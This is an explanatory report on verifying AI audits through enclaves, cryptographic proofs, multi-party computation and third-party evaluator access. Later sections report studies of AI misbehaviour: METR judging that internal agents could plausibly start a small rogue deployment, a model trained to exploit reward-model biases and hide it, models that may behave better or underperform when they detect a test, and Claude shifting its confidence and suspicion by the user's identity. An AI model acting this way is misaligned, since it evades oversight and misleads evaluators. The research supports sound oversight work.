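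The 16-bit model on the GPU scored 7.5 points higher on the multiple-choice questions. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to its higher precision and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. Badly formatted answers may explain some of the gap, because the enclave's score rises to 57.4% when replies the test program couldn't read are left out. A provider that used the optional first step would still be publishing the score of a model that may differ noticeably from the one it serves.

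Enclaves that include a GPU are much faster. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to reduce the overhead to as little as five times the cost of ordinary GPU inference, and later measurements are lower. In 2026, Schambach and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H200 and reported a throughput overhead of 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time and 35% when it handled 64 together. A 63% overhead would raise the GPU price in the table from $0.12 to about $0.20, although GPUs that support enclaves usually cost more to rent.

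These figures are still well above the "less than 5%" that Trask and colleagues quote from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post. The H200 test used a small model and short prompts, and the overhead fell as the GPU got more work at once, so larger jobs may have less overhead. The researchers, some of whom work for Scontain, found that Scontain's enclave software added no significant overhead of its own, so the slowdown came from the sealed hardware.

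Companies already use such enclaves commercially. For example, Google Cloud runs part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute service in enclaves with NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs. So cost no longer seems to be the main obstacle to a sealed audit of a model that fits on one GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues leave evaluation across a cluster of linked enclaves to future work.

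### A pilot with public stand-ins

In 2024, OpenMined tried out a sealed evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation and have a secure enclave enforce the agreement. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither side used anything secret. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

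Each organisation set up a server running PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software. Each server held the real model or dataset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher used the mock versions to write and test the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Staff at both organisations reviewed, approved and signed the code.

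The enclave was a machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. It received the model and the questions through encrypted channels, ran the approved code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. Services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation.

The arrangement would have hidden a real dataset from Anthropic and real weights from the institute. But Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, as Beers and Toner point out, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. The OpenMined team listed showing the architecture as a problem to solve, and a developer of a closed model would probably object to it.

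With everyone on the same call, writing, approving and running the computation in the pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner say only that the evaluation ran in "under two hours". Trask and colleagues conclude that reaching agreement takes longer than computing, but that result was almost inevitable with five questions and a tiny model. The participants also found the technical details hard to follow, and asked for something like the padlock icon that shows a website's connection is secure.

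The pilot reported no score for GPT-2, and a score would have meant little. Because GPT-2 is a public model, the pilot also couldn't show whether a company's lawyers and security staff would approve the use of proprietary weights.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first such trials in which both sides had real secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call them "double-blind" because the evaluator can't see the weights and Google can't see the test prompts. The trials used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google describes as "frontier class". But the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (Google, 2025) dates from July 2025, and Google now also offers Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A leak of the 2.5 Flash-Lite weights would have harmed Google less than a leak of its best model.

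The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model first. Miles Brundage, who led the proposal for grading audits by AI Assurance Levels, works there. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own secret prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

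Both trials used PySyft and enclaves on Google's cloud. In the AVERI trial, the enclave had an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Google sent the model's weights and the software that runs it into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the replies, which its own staff judged. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies.

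In OpenMined's procedure, the enclave runs code only after both parties have approved it. Approval was harder than in the 2024 pilot because Google also wanted to keep some of its code secret, and AVERI had to be sure that the code wouldn't send AVERI's prompts out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting a party black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list could include a function that adds two tables of numbers, for example, but not one that sends data over a network. The other party can then approve the code without reading all of it.

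The trial only partly achieved this. Gemini's software relies on Google's own functions as well as open-source ones, and replacing Google's functions would have taken too much engineering. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect some of the code that went into the enclave or check it against a list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

Trask and colleagues disclose two other weaknesses. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild it and compare the hashes, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services both sign and verify the attestation report.

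Together, these weaknesses gave Google a lot of influence over a test that was meant to keep secrets from Google. It owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI couldn't read, and vouched for the enclave. Because Google was also the company being tested, it had an interest in the data. That weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to break them, and that this is unlikely if neither has much interest in the data. Trask and colleagues' phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is therefore too strong for what AVERI got.

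AVERI's prompts were still much safer than they would have been with an ordinary API. Questions are probably most likely to leak by accident, when someone stores them in a log that later ends up in training data. The enclave makes such accidents very unlikely. It could not have stopped a determined effort by Google to get the questions, but nothing suggests that Google made one.

The published accounts don't include Gemini's results or the number of prompts, so they show that the procedure can work with a commercial model but not how safe that model is. The trials also didn't include an attempt to break the secrecy, which would have tested it most directly.

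The trials also did not establish that Google's customers get the model that AVERI tested. In the last step of Attestable Audits, customers receive proof with every reply, but the procedure used in the trials has no equivalent. AVERI couldn't examine the weights, so it had to rely on Google to load the right ones. An evaluator could reduce this risk by sending some unimportant questions to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the replies, but comparing text can easily miss a quantised copy.

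The enclave protects both sides' secrets, but Google can't check how AVERI's staff judged Gemini's replies, since only AVERI saw them. If AVERI had reported that Gemini often gave dangerous answers, Google would have had to take AVERI's word for it or ask to see the evidence, which would have meant revealing some of the prompts.

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two organizations will use PySyft and its successors to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The results are meant to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI, including its effects on productivity. The announcement names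 no developer that has agreed to have its models tested this way.

### What the parties still have to trust

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. If its secret keys leaked, an attacker could sign a false report that an unsealed machine is sealed. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in enclaves from several manufacturers. Some let attackers infer secrets from side effects of the computation, while others let them interfere with the computation or its memory. Manufacturers usually release updates or reply that they never promised protection against someone with physical access to the machine.

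Updates work well with attestation, because the signed report includes the firmware version and a party can refuse to send data to an outdated machine. The exclusion of physical attacks is more worrying for audits, because a developer that hosts the enclave, as Google did, has physical access to the machine as well as the strongest motive to look inside.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result more credible, but it also increases the risk of a leak, since a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model's weights and the audit questions. Cryptographic proofs don't require trusting a chip maker, but they are orders of magnitude slower.

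The parties also have to trust the published code, and reading it properly takes a lot of work. When the security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed Private AI Compute, another of Google's enclave services, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. They did not review the AMD-based platform underneath. The 28 minutes in the 2024 pilot covered only a short evaluation program, not the software it ran on. Few auditors could afford a full review, so most would have to rely on someone else's.

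Whoever approves the questions can also limit what an audit finds. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's projects up to early 2025, the model's owner could refuse any question. In one, the video platform Dailymotion let researchers study whether its recommendations favoured sexually suggestive videos. They found no disproportionate effect, but a company that expected a worse answer could have refused the study. Beers and Toner therefore want laws requiring companies to allow important research. Attestable Audits gives the provider less control, because the auditor and the regulator choose the questions and don't show them to the provider. But the provider still has to agree to load its model, unless a law compels it to.

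Finally, an enclave will attest to a test's result whether or not the test is any good. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate means only that the benchmark found no critical weaknesses. The benchmark's prompts are artificial, it omits some important hazards, and its scores vary with the choice of prompts. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help if the model behaves better, or shows less than its full ability, when it detects a test.

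Secrecy can make a bad test harder to spot. Anyone can check a public benchmark for ambiguous questions or wrong answers, but with a secret one they have to rely on the auditor's competence. The auditor could publish the questions after the audit, and the hash in the public log would prove that these were the questions it used. It would then have to write new ones for the next audit.

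## Audits that replace the third party with cryptographic proof

With an enclave, the two sides trust a chip maker instead of an auditor. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, describes a method in which the provider audits itself and publishes a mathematical proof that it did the calculation correctly. Anyone can check the proof, so in principle nobody has to trust a third party.

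### The case against trusted third parties

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues object that trusted third parties must see trade secrets, are expensive because the work takes rare expertise, and need strong security to prevent leaks. They add that providers and users often have no candidate they both trust.

Some audits don't require access to secrets. Checking whether a company trained its model on copyrighted photographs requires searching the training data, but AVERI tested Gemini without seeing its weights, and a fairness audit may need only queries. Proofs also don't remove the need for expertise, since someone still has to decide what to test, write the test as a program and interpret the result. The security objection to third-party audits is stronger, because the weights could leak from any auditor who has a copy.

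The paper offers no cases or figures to support the last objection, and an obvious reply is that companies already open their books to financial auditors. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite an average cost of $13 million for auditing an S&P 500 company to show how cheap their own method is. The figure also shows that large companies can afford outside audits and accept the exposure, although the law gives listed companies little choice.

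But people trust financial auditors partly because of the institutions around them. Toreini, Mehrnezhad and van Moorsel (2023) point out in *Fairness as a Service (FaaS)* that accountants have established qualifications and certifications, while nothing similar exists for measuring fairness in machine learning. Model weights are also more tempting to steal than financial accounts, because whoever obtains them can run the product. The comparison suggests that widely trusted AI auditors could emerge, but a provider and a customer who need an audit now may not find such an auditor.

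### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, relies on commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To commit to some data, the provider combines it with a random number and publishes a hash of the result. The random number keeps the data hidden. Without it, anyone could work out a yes-or-no entry by hashing both possibilities and seeing which one matched.

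A zero-knowledge proof shows that the provider knows a secret w for which

C(x, w) = y,

where C is an agreed calculation, x is the public input and y is the public output. For a hosted model, w would be the weights, x a question and y the answer. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, explain that the provider first has to rewrite the calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers.

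Even rounding needs its own equation. To prove that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number, ZkAudit requires a number r such that

2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

If a is 9 and c is 4, the correct answer, b = 2, gives 22 = 16 + 6, so r = 6. A wrong answer, such as b = 3, would need r = −2, which the rule forbids. For functions that don't reduce to simple arithmetic, the provider shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

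A large calculation produces an enormous number of such equations. The provider encodes all the values as polynomials and commits to them. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, so the verifier will almost certainly detect a false value by checking a few random points, without repeating the calculation. Random masking values prevent the checked points from revealing anything about w. The provider can also derive the points from a hash of its own commitments, which lets it publish one proof that anyone can check later.

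### How ZkAudit works

The first four steps deal with training and the last two with the audit itself:

1. The provider commits to every training example and publishes the commitments.
2. A public source of random numbers sets the order in which training uses the examples. Otherwise, the provider could choose an order that plants hidden behaviour in the model.
3. The provider trains the model, starting from random weights or a public model. For each batch of examples, it proves that it updated the weights correctly.
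4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. A user sends the provider an audit function, which is a program that takes the data and the weights and returns a result.
6. The provider runs the function and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

One of the trial audits checked whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular title, by comparing the title's score with those of randomly chosen films. To estimate its rank to within a margin ε with confidence 1 − δ, the audit needs

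n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

films. At 90% confidence, that is 600 films for a margin of 5 percentage points and 14,979 for a margin of 1 point. In 2024 the two versions cost $0.42 and $10.59 in cloud computing. A search for copyrighted pictures among the 1,020 training photographs of a flower classifier cost $108. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

These prices exclude the proof of training, which cost much more. For an image classifier, it cost at least $282, and the lowest price required the provider to accept slightly lower accuracy. For the recommender, it cost about $4,200, an estimate based on another audit that trained the model twice and cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues observe that $8,456 is only 0.07% of the cost of an average financial audit, but that compares auditing one small recommender with auditing an entire corporation.

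ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, which some providers also want to keep secret. It doesn't detect poisoned data. If someone plants examples that teach a classifier to make certain mistakes, the proof will still be valid, because the provider did train on those examples. The image classifiers in the trials started from public models, so the copyright search covered the flower photographs but not the public models' training data.

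The provider also sees the audit function, including any test questions in it, so an auditor who needs to keep the questions secret is better off using an enclave.

### What proofs cost for large language models

ZkAudit's proofs cover only the model the provider committed to, so the provider could still serve customers a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and mention Volkswagen, whose software made cars behave differently in emissions tests than on the road. To close the gap with cryptography alone, a provider would have to prove that each reply it sends came from the committed model.

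Two systems from November 2026 do this for large language models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes one for open models, and *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces the other, FlashProve. The table combines Solberg's figures for both systems with the FlashProve overhead reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

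| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token) |
| Speed on one GPU | 44 tokens per second | 111 tokens per second |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply | One token, by default |
| Are the weights hidden? | No | Yes |

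The multiples aren't directly comparable because the systems have different baselines and ran on different GPUs. Both are a great improvement on zkLLM, which in 2024 could take almost 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model with up to 13 billion parameters. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Not every recent design works at this scale. In March, *NanoZK* (2026) had measured proofs only for complete layers much narrower than GPT-2's, and projected the cost for GPT-2 itself.

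Proving a request of 4,096 tokens with Sable takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. Proving every reply would multiply a provider's computing bill by more than 40, which few customers would pay for. An audit is more affordable, since proofs for 10,000 such requests would cost about $640. They would take up 1.4 terabytes, and checking them on one processor core would take 53 hours.

However, Sable doesn't hide its secret inputs, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve does hide them, but by default it only proves that one token was the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve would accept a reply that the provider had cut short, and it doesn't check random sampling, which Sable does.

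Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because rounding differences between machines would make an exact proof impossible. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token in 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that such proofs cover a substitute rather than the model providers run, and proposes checking random samples of the original calculation.

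A provider could avoid this problem by serving the whole-number version, but then the auditor should test that version too. It may perform nearly as well as the original. Sable's whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

Proofs of training are less advanced. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving a test on 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Developers train language models on far more text, so these figures don't show how long proving a whole training run would take.

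Language models increasingly use tools such as web search. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only the model's own calculation. A provider could run the right model, feed it invented search results, and still produce a valid proof.

### Arc and the auditor who sees the wrong data

Suppose several banks pool their data to train a credit model, and an applicant it rejected asks for an audit. Everyone trusts the auditor, and the banks give it whatever it requests. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) argue in *Holding Secrets Accountable* that this isn't enough, because a bank might hand over a cleaned-up dataset or a newer model, deliberately or by mistake. Even an honest auditor needs proof that the data and model it examines are the ones that produced the decision.

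The Arc system mainly uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. Each secret number is split into random-looking shares, one for each computer. For example, 7 could become 12, 30 and −35. The computers can add two secret numbers by each adding the shares it holds, but they have to exchange messages to multiply the numbers.

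During training, each bank commits to its data, and the computers commit to the resulting model. The computers and the banks then sign a receipt that lists these commitments. When the model assesses an applicant, the computers also commit to the application and the decision, and add these commitments to the receipt. The applicant keeps the receipt, which was 720 bytes in the tests.

In an audit, the applicant presents the receipt, the banks resubmit their data to the joint calculation, and the model's owner resubmits the model. The computers check everything against the commitments before they run the audit function, which might estimate how much each bank's data contributed to the refusal. If an input doesn't match, the system identifies who supplied it. It also rejects requests about decisions that the model never made.

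Hashing a whole model inside a multi-party computation is very slow, so Arc treats the model's weights x₁, x₂ and so on as a polynomial:

g(z) = x₁z + x₂z² + x₃z³ + …

The owner commits to a polynomial, g, built from the model's weights. During the audit, the computers choose a random point β and calculate g(β) from their shares. The owner must then prove that the committed polynomial has the same value at β. Suppose the weights are 3, 1 and 2 and β is 10. Then g(β) is 30 + 100 + 2,000 = 2,130. If the owner had changed the last weight to 5, the computers would get 5,130 instead. A random mask hides the true value.

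This makes the check fast compared with the rest of the work. One pass through the training data took 15 hours for an image classifier with 3.9 million parameters, and Arc's checks added 4.1 minutes, compared with 9.8 hours for hashing. But the pass took 15 hours because of multi-party computation, since one ordinary GPU needs minutes at most. The 15-hour figure also depends on the computers following the protocol and sharing a fast local network.

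Waiwitlikhit and colleagues rejected multi-party computation because of the expense of communication between participants. They estimated that, with protection against cheating participants, training an eight-layer image classifier could require 5 petabytes of communication, or $450,000 in cloud fees.

Arc also replaces the trusted auditor with a group of organisations that each run a computer. At least one of them has to be honest, and faster versions need an honest majority. In the three-computer arrangement that Lycklama and colleagues tested, any two operators could combine their shares and read everything, so the banks would have to find three organisations they trust not to collude.

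### Fairness as a Service and the auditor's arithmetic

Toreini and colleagues address the narrower problem of whether the auditor added up the results correctly. In their system, many volunteers query a model as ordinary users. Each volunteer records three yes-or-no facts, which have eight possible combinations: whether they belong to a protected group, what answer they should have received, and what answer they got.

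Each volunteer encrypts the combination and proves that it is one of the eight, without revealing which. A central service posts the encrypted entries on a public board and multiplies them. The random numbers that hide the individual entries then cancel out, leaving only the total.

The total shows how many volunteers reported each combination, because each combination has its own value. With six volunteers, the values are 1, 8, 64 and so on. A total of 83 can only come from three reports of the first, two of the second and one of the third, since 83 = 3 × 1 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 64. Anyone can check the announced total by multiplying the entries on the board again.

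This check would be useful even for the paper's own formulas, which mistakenly divide the number of favourable answers in each group by the number of all volunteers instead of the number in that group. If 80 of 100 volunteers are men and the model approves half of each sex, the formulas give 0.40 for men and 0.10 for women instead of 0.50 for both. Anyone can redo the division correctly because the total reveals all eight counts.

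The encryption and proofs for one volunteer took about 15 seconds on a laptop. Toreini and colleagues estimate that a 56-core server would need roughly an hour and a half to check 1,000 volunteers' entries and compute the result.

The paper describes the system as needing no trusted third party, but the proofs show only that each entry is valid, not that it is true. A volunteer can report an answer the model never gave. The service selects the volunteers, so it could choose sympathetic ones. The system also assumes that the provider can't tell volunteers from other users.

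### Comparing proofs, enclaves and multi-party computation

Scaramuzza and colleagues compare the three approaches, using their own measurements for proofs and published ones for the others.

| Method | Cost | Data exchanged | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | About 100,000 times the plain calculation, for very small models | 21 to 33 kilobytes | The cryptography is sound |
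| Enclave | 1.05 to 2.13 times, for image classifiers | Kilobytes | The chip is secure |
| Multi-party computation | 30 seconds to classify one image with ResNet-50 | Gigabytes | The parties don't collude |

The figures come from different models and machines, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. The multiple for proofs is so large partly because the computation was so small. One model, with 110 parameters, answered in 4.7 microseconds, while the proof took about 0.6 seconds. The multiples of 41 to 95 for Sable and FlashProve are a better guide to large models.

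*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) finds that communication accounts for much of the overhead of multi-party computation for language models. Another drawback for audits is that all the parties have to be online together, whereas an auditor can check a saved zero-knowledge proof months later. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore recommend proofs for occasional audits of individual answers, and enclaves or sampling for busy services.

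Their comparison also includes Arc and lists it as relying only on cryptography. That is misleading, because Arc's secure-computation version also needs honest computers.

### What still has to be trusted

Scaramuzza and colleagues write that zero-knowledge auditing "doesn't completely eliminate the need for trust, but it relocates it". Some of that trust moves to the cryptography. One version of ZkAudit depends on public parameters that more than 75 participants generated together. The participants could forge proofs only if every one of them had colluded. The software could also contain errors. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in the proof-checking language Lean, but only tested the programs that carry it out.

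A large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind that version of ZkAudit. Sable and FlashProve use hash functions, which researchers expect to withstand quantum computers better. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the two companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the statement is not evidence against any particular scheme described here.

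People also have to trust whoever chose the audit function. ZkAudit's copyright search compares numerical summaries of pictures, so its result depends on how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. A provider that sets a strict enough threshold can truthfully prove that it found no copies. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that the provider can also refuse to run a function that would reveal too much.

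Finally, a commitment fixes the data without showing that they are accurate or representative. The provider of the pneumonia classifier could commit to a test set without any blurred scans, then prove that the classifier catches 95% of the cases in it. The proof would be valid, but the hospital would learn little from it about how the classifier performs on its own patients. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a complete audit needs separate checks of where the data came from and how the provider prepared them. For medical images, someone the hospital trusts has to vouch for the choice of scans and the diagnoses attached to them.

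## What access outside evaluators of frontier models receive

When outsiders test a frontier model, the developer and the evaluator usually sign an agreement on what the evaluator may see, how long it has and what it may publish. Developers rarely use enclaves or cryptographic proofs for these tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that people outside the agreement rarely see its terms, and that the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

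Evaluators that work this way include METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues.

### What evaluators do and how long they get

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how AI developers in the forum use outside evaluators. An evaluator may check the developer's own safety work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise and labour that the developer lacks. An evaluator who only supplies expertise and labour is helping to produce the developer's evidence, so the public learns little from that work about whether to believe the developer.

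Evaluators can check the developer's work by repeating its tests. The forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. It warns that repeating a test may be impossible if that would reveal the developer's intellectual property or require infrastructure the developer can't share securely.

The evaluator can also read the developer's safety argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. METR has done this with several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of one on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In another report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

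Readers could not fully check that verdict. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the model. METR had seen some of this evidence in other work with the company, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with a model before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, an evaluator can run tests it already has. With several weeks, it can design tests for the particular model and repeat those that went wrong, which matters because a bug in a test can make a model seem to lack a dangerous skill. Longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time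 and can delay a release.

### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess whole companies periodically instead of one model at a time. METR tried this in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March.

Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities and about how the company used and monitored AI agents internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust. An evaluator with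 access only to the public products could not have answered this question, because the answer depended on unreleased models and each company's internal monitoring.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR calls this an improvement on earlier contracts, some of which required it to submit reports for approval.

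METR also acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could have withdrawn before approving its information, and METR would not have told the public, so readers can't tell whether another company started the process and left when it didn't like the results. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

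METR stands by its conclusions but says its work depends on strong relationships with the companies. An evaluator that needs a company's future cooperation has a reason to be lenient, even if its contract gives it full editorial control.

### The dispute over black-box access

Cen and colleagues hold that black-box access is often enough for an audit, while Casper and colleagues hold that it is not. Hurel and colleagues summarise some of Casper's objections. Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they think of. They may also misidentify the cause of a model's behaviour if they try to explain it from its outputs alone.

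The two sides partly have different audits in mind. Someone who asks whether a hiring tool discriminates wants an average over many applicants. The auditors trained by Goyal and colleagues could estimate such an average almost as well from outputs alone. A safety evaluator often wants to know whether any input would get the model to help build a weapon, and 10,000 failed attempts don't rule that out, because an attacker may still succeed with a cleverer one.

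Deeper access can make rare behaviour much easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the outputs needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An evaluator with access to log probabilities can feed the model the answer and calculate its probability in a single pass. This works only if the evaluator already knows which answer to look for.

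Access to activations can help with that search. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that evaluators attack a model's safeguards more effectively when they can see its internal state than when they can only send queries. They add that black-box testing of the public product can be especially misleading, because its filters may hide what the model can do and its usage limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers. A developer can fix both problems by giving evaluators an unfiltered version and a higher limit, without revealing any internals.

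### An experiment with a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested how well auditors with different access could find a flaw the researchers had planted in a language model. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. It also began to exploit biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

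Four teams had three days to investigate a model whose objective they knew nothing about. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used interpretability tools, which look for meaningful patterns in a model's activations, along with behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

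The result fits Casper's view, but four teams are too few to settle the question. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the black-box team. Even if deeper access raised the success rate from 50% to 90%, researchers would need about 20 teams with each kind of access to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

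The black-box team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The training data were probably unusually helpful because they contained documents describing the biases the model exploited, and such documents are unlikely to exist for a flaw that arises by accident.

*AuditBench*, a larger study from 2026, gave a different impression. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 language models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI agent investigate them with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't improve the agent's results.

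This suggests that access to the weights helps an auditor little without the tools and skill to interpret them. The result doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, since a human expert might use the same white-box tools better than the agent did. Both studies also used planted flaws, and nobody knows how closely those resemble the flaws that ordinary training produces.

### When the model recognises the evaluator

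A model's behaviour can depend on who appears to be asking, even if the provider is honest and serves everyone the same weights. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this effect in *User awareness in frontier models*, published in August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's account email address in the text the model reads. Researchers used this to present Claude with 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known AI people, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, a quarter were celebrities from other fields, and the rest were ordinary Americans. Claude had the same tasks for each identity: choose an action in a dilemma and state how confident it was that it would follow through, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade another answer, and respond to borderline requests.

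When the user appeared to be a well-known AI person, Claude's stated confidence in its own actions was 1.4 percentage points lower on average than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades out of 10 were 0.11 points lower. Some individuals had a much larger effect. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence in its own actions fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. Claude was 14 points more likely to treat Emily Bender's borderline requests as suspicious.

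The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an evaluator's work address might affect the results even if the model doesn't recognise the evaluator's name. The researchers also tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. It lowered 22 models' stated confidence in their own actions compared with an ordinary user's identity, and the change was statistically significant in 16.

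Reading the models' reasoning is becoming less useful for spotting this. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of the reasoning the researchers examined, but the newest GPT and Claude models mentioned it less than 3% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. Raw reasoning was some of the most valuable material METR received in its pilot, but in most of these models it would no longer have revealed the effect.

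These shifts are small, and the researchers found none that was obviously harmful. A 1.5-point change in stated confidence is unlikely to reverse the result of a safety evaluation. A more serious concern is that many evaluations use invented people and companies, so they could miss behaviour that a model shows only towards real ones. Evaluators could use ordinary-looking accounts, but models can identify some authors from their writing style alone.

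Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports a disagreement about how auditors should examine models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that having people review random conversations doesn't help them anticipate new problems.

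### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can both report finding no serious risk even if one checked much more than the other. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit of a frontier AI company state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), one of four grades of confidence. The table gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Main access | Duration | Cost | Ready | Still taken on trust |
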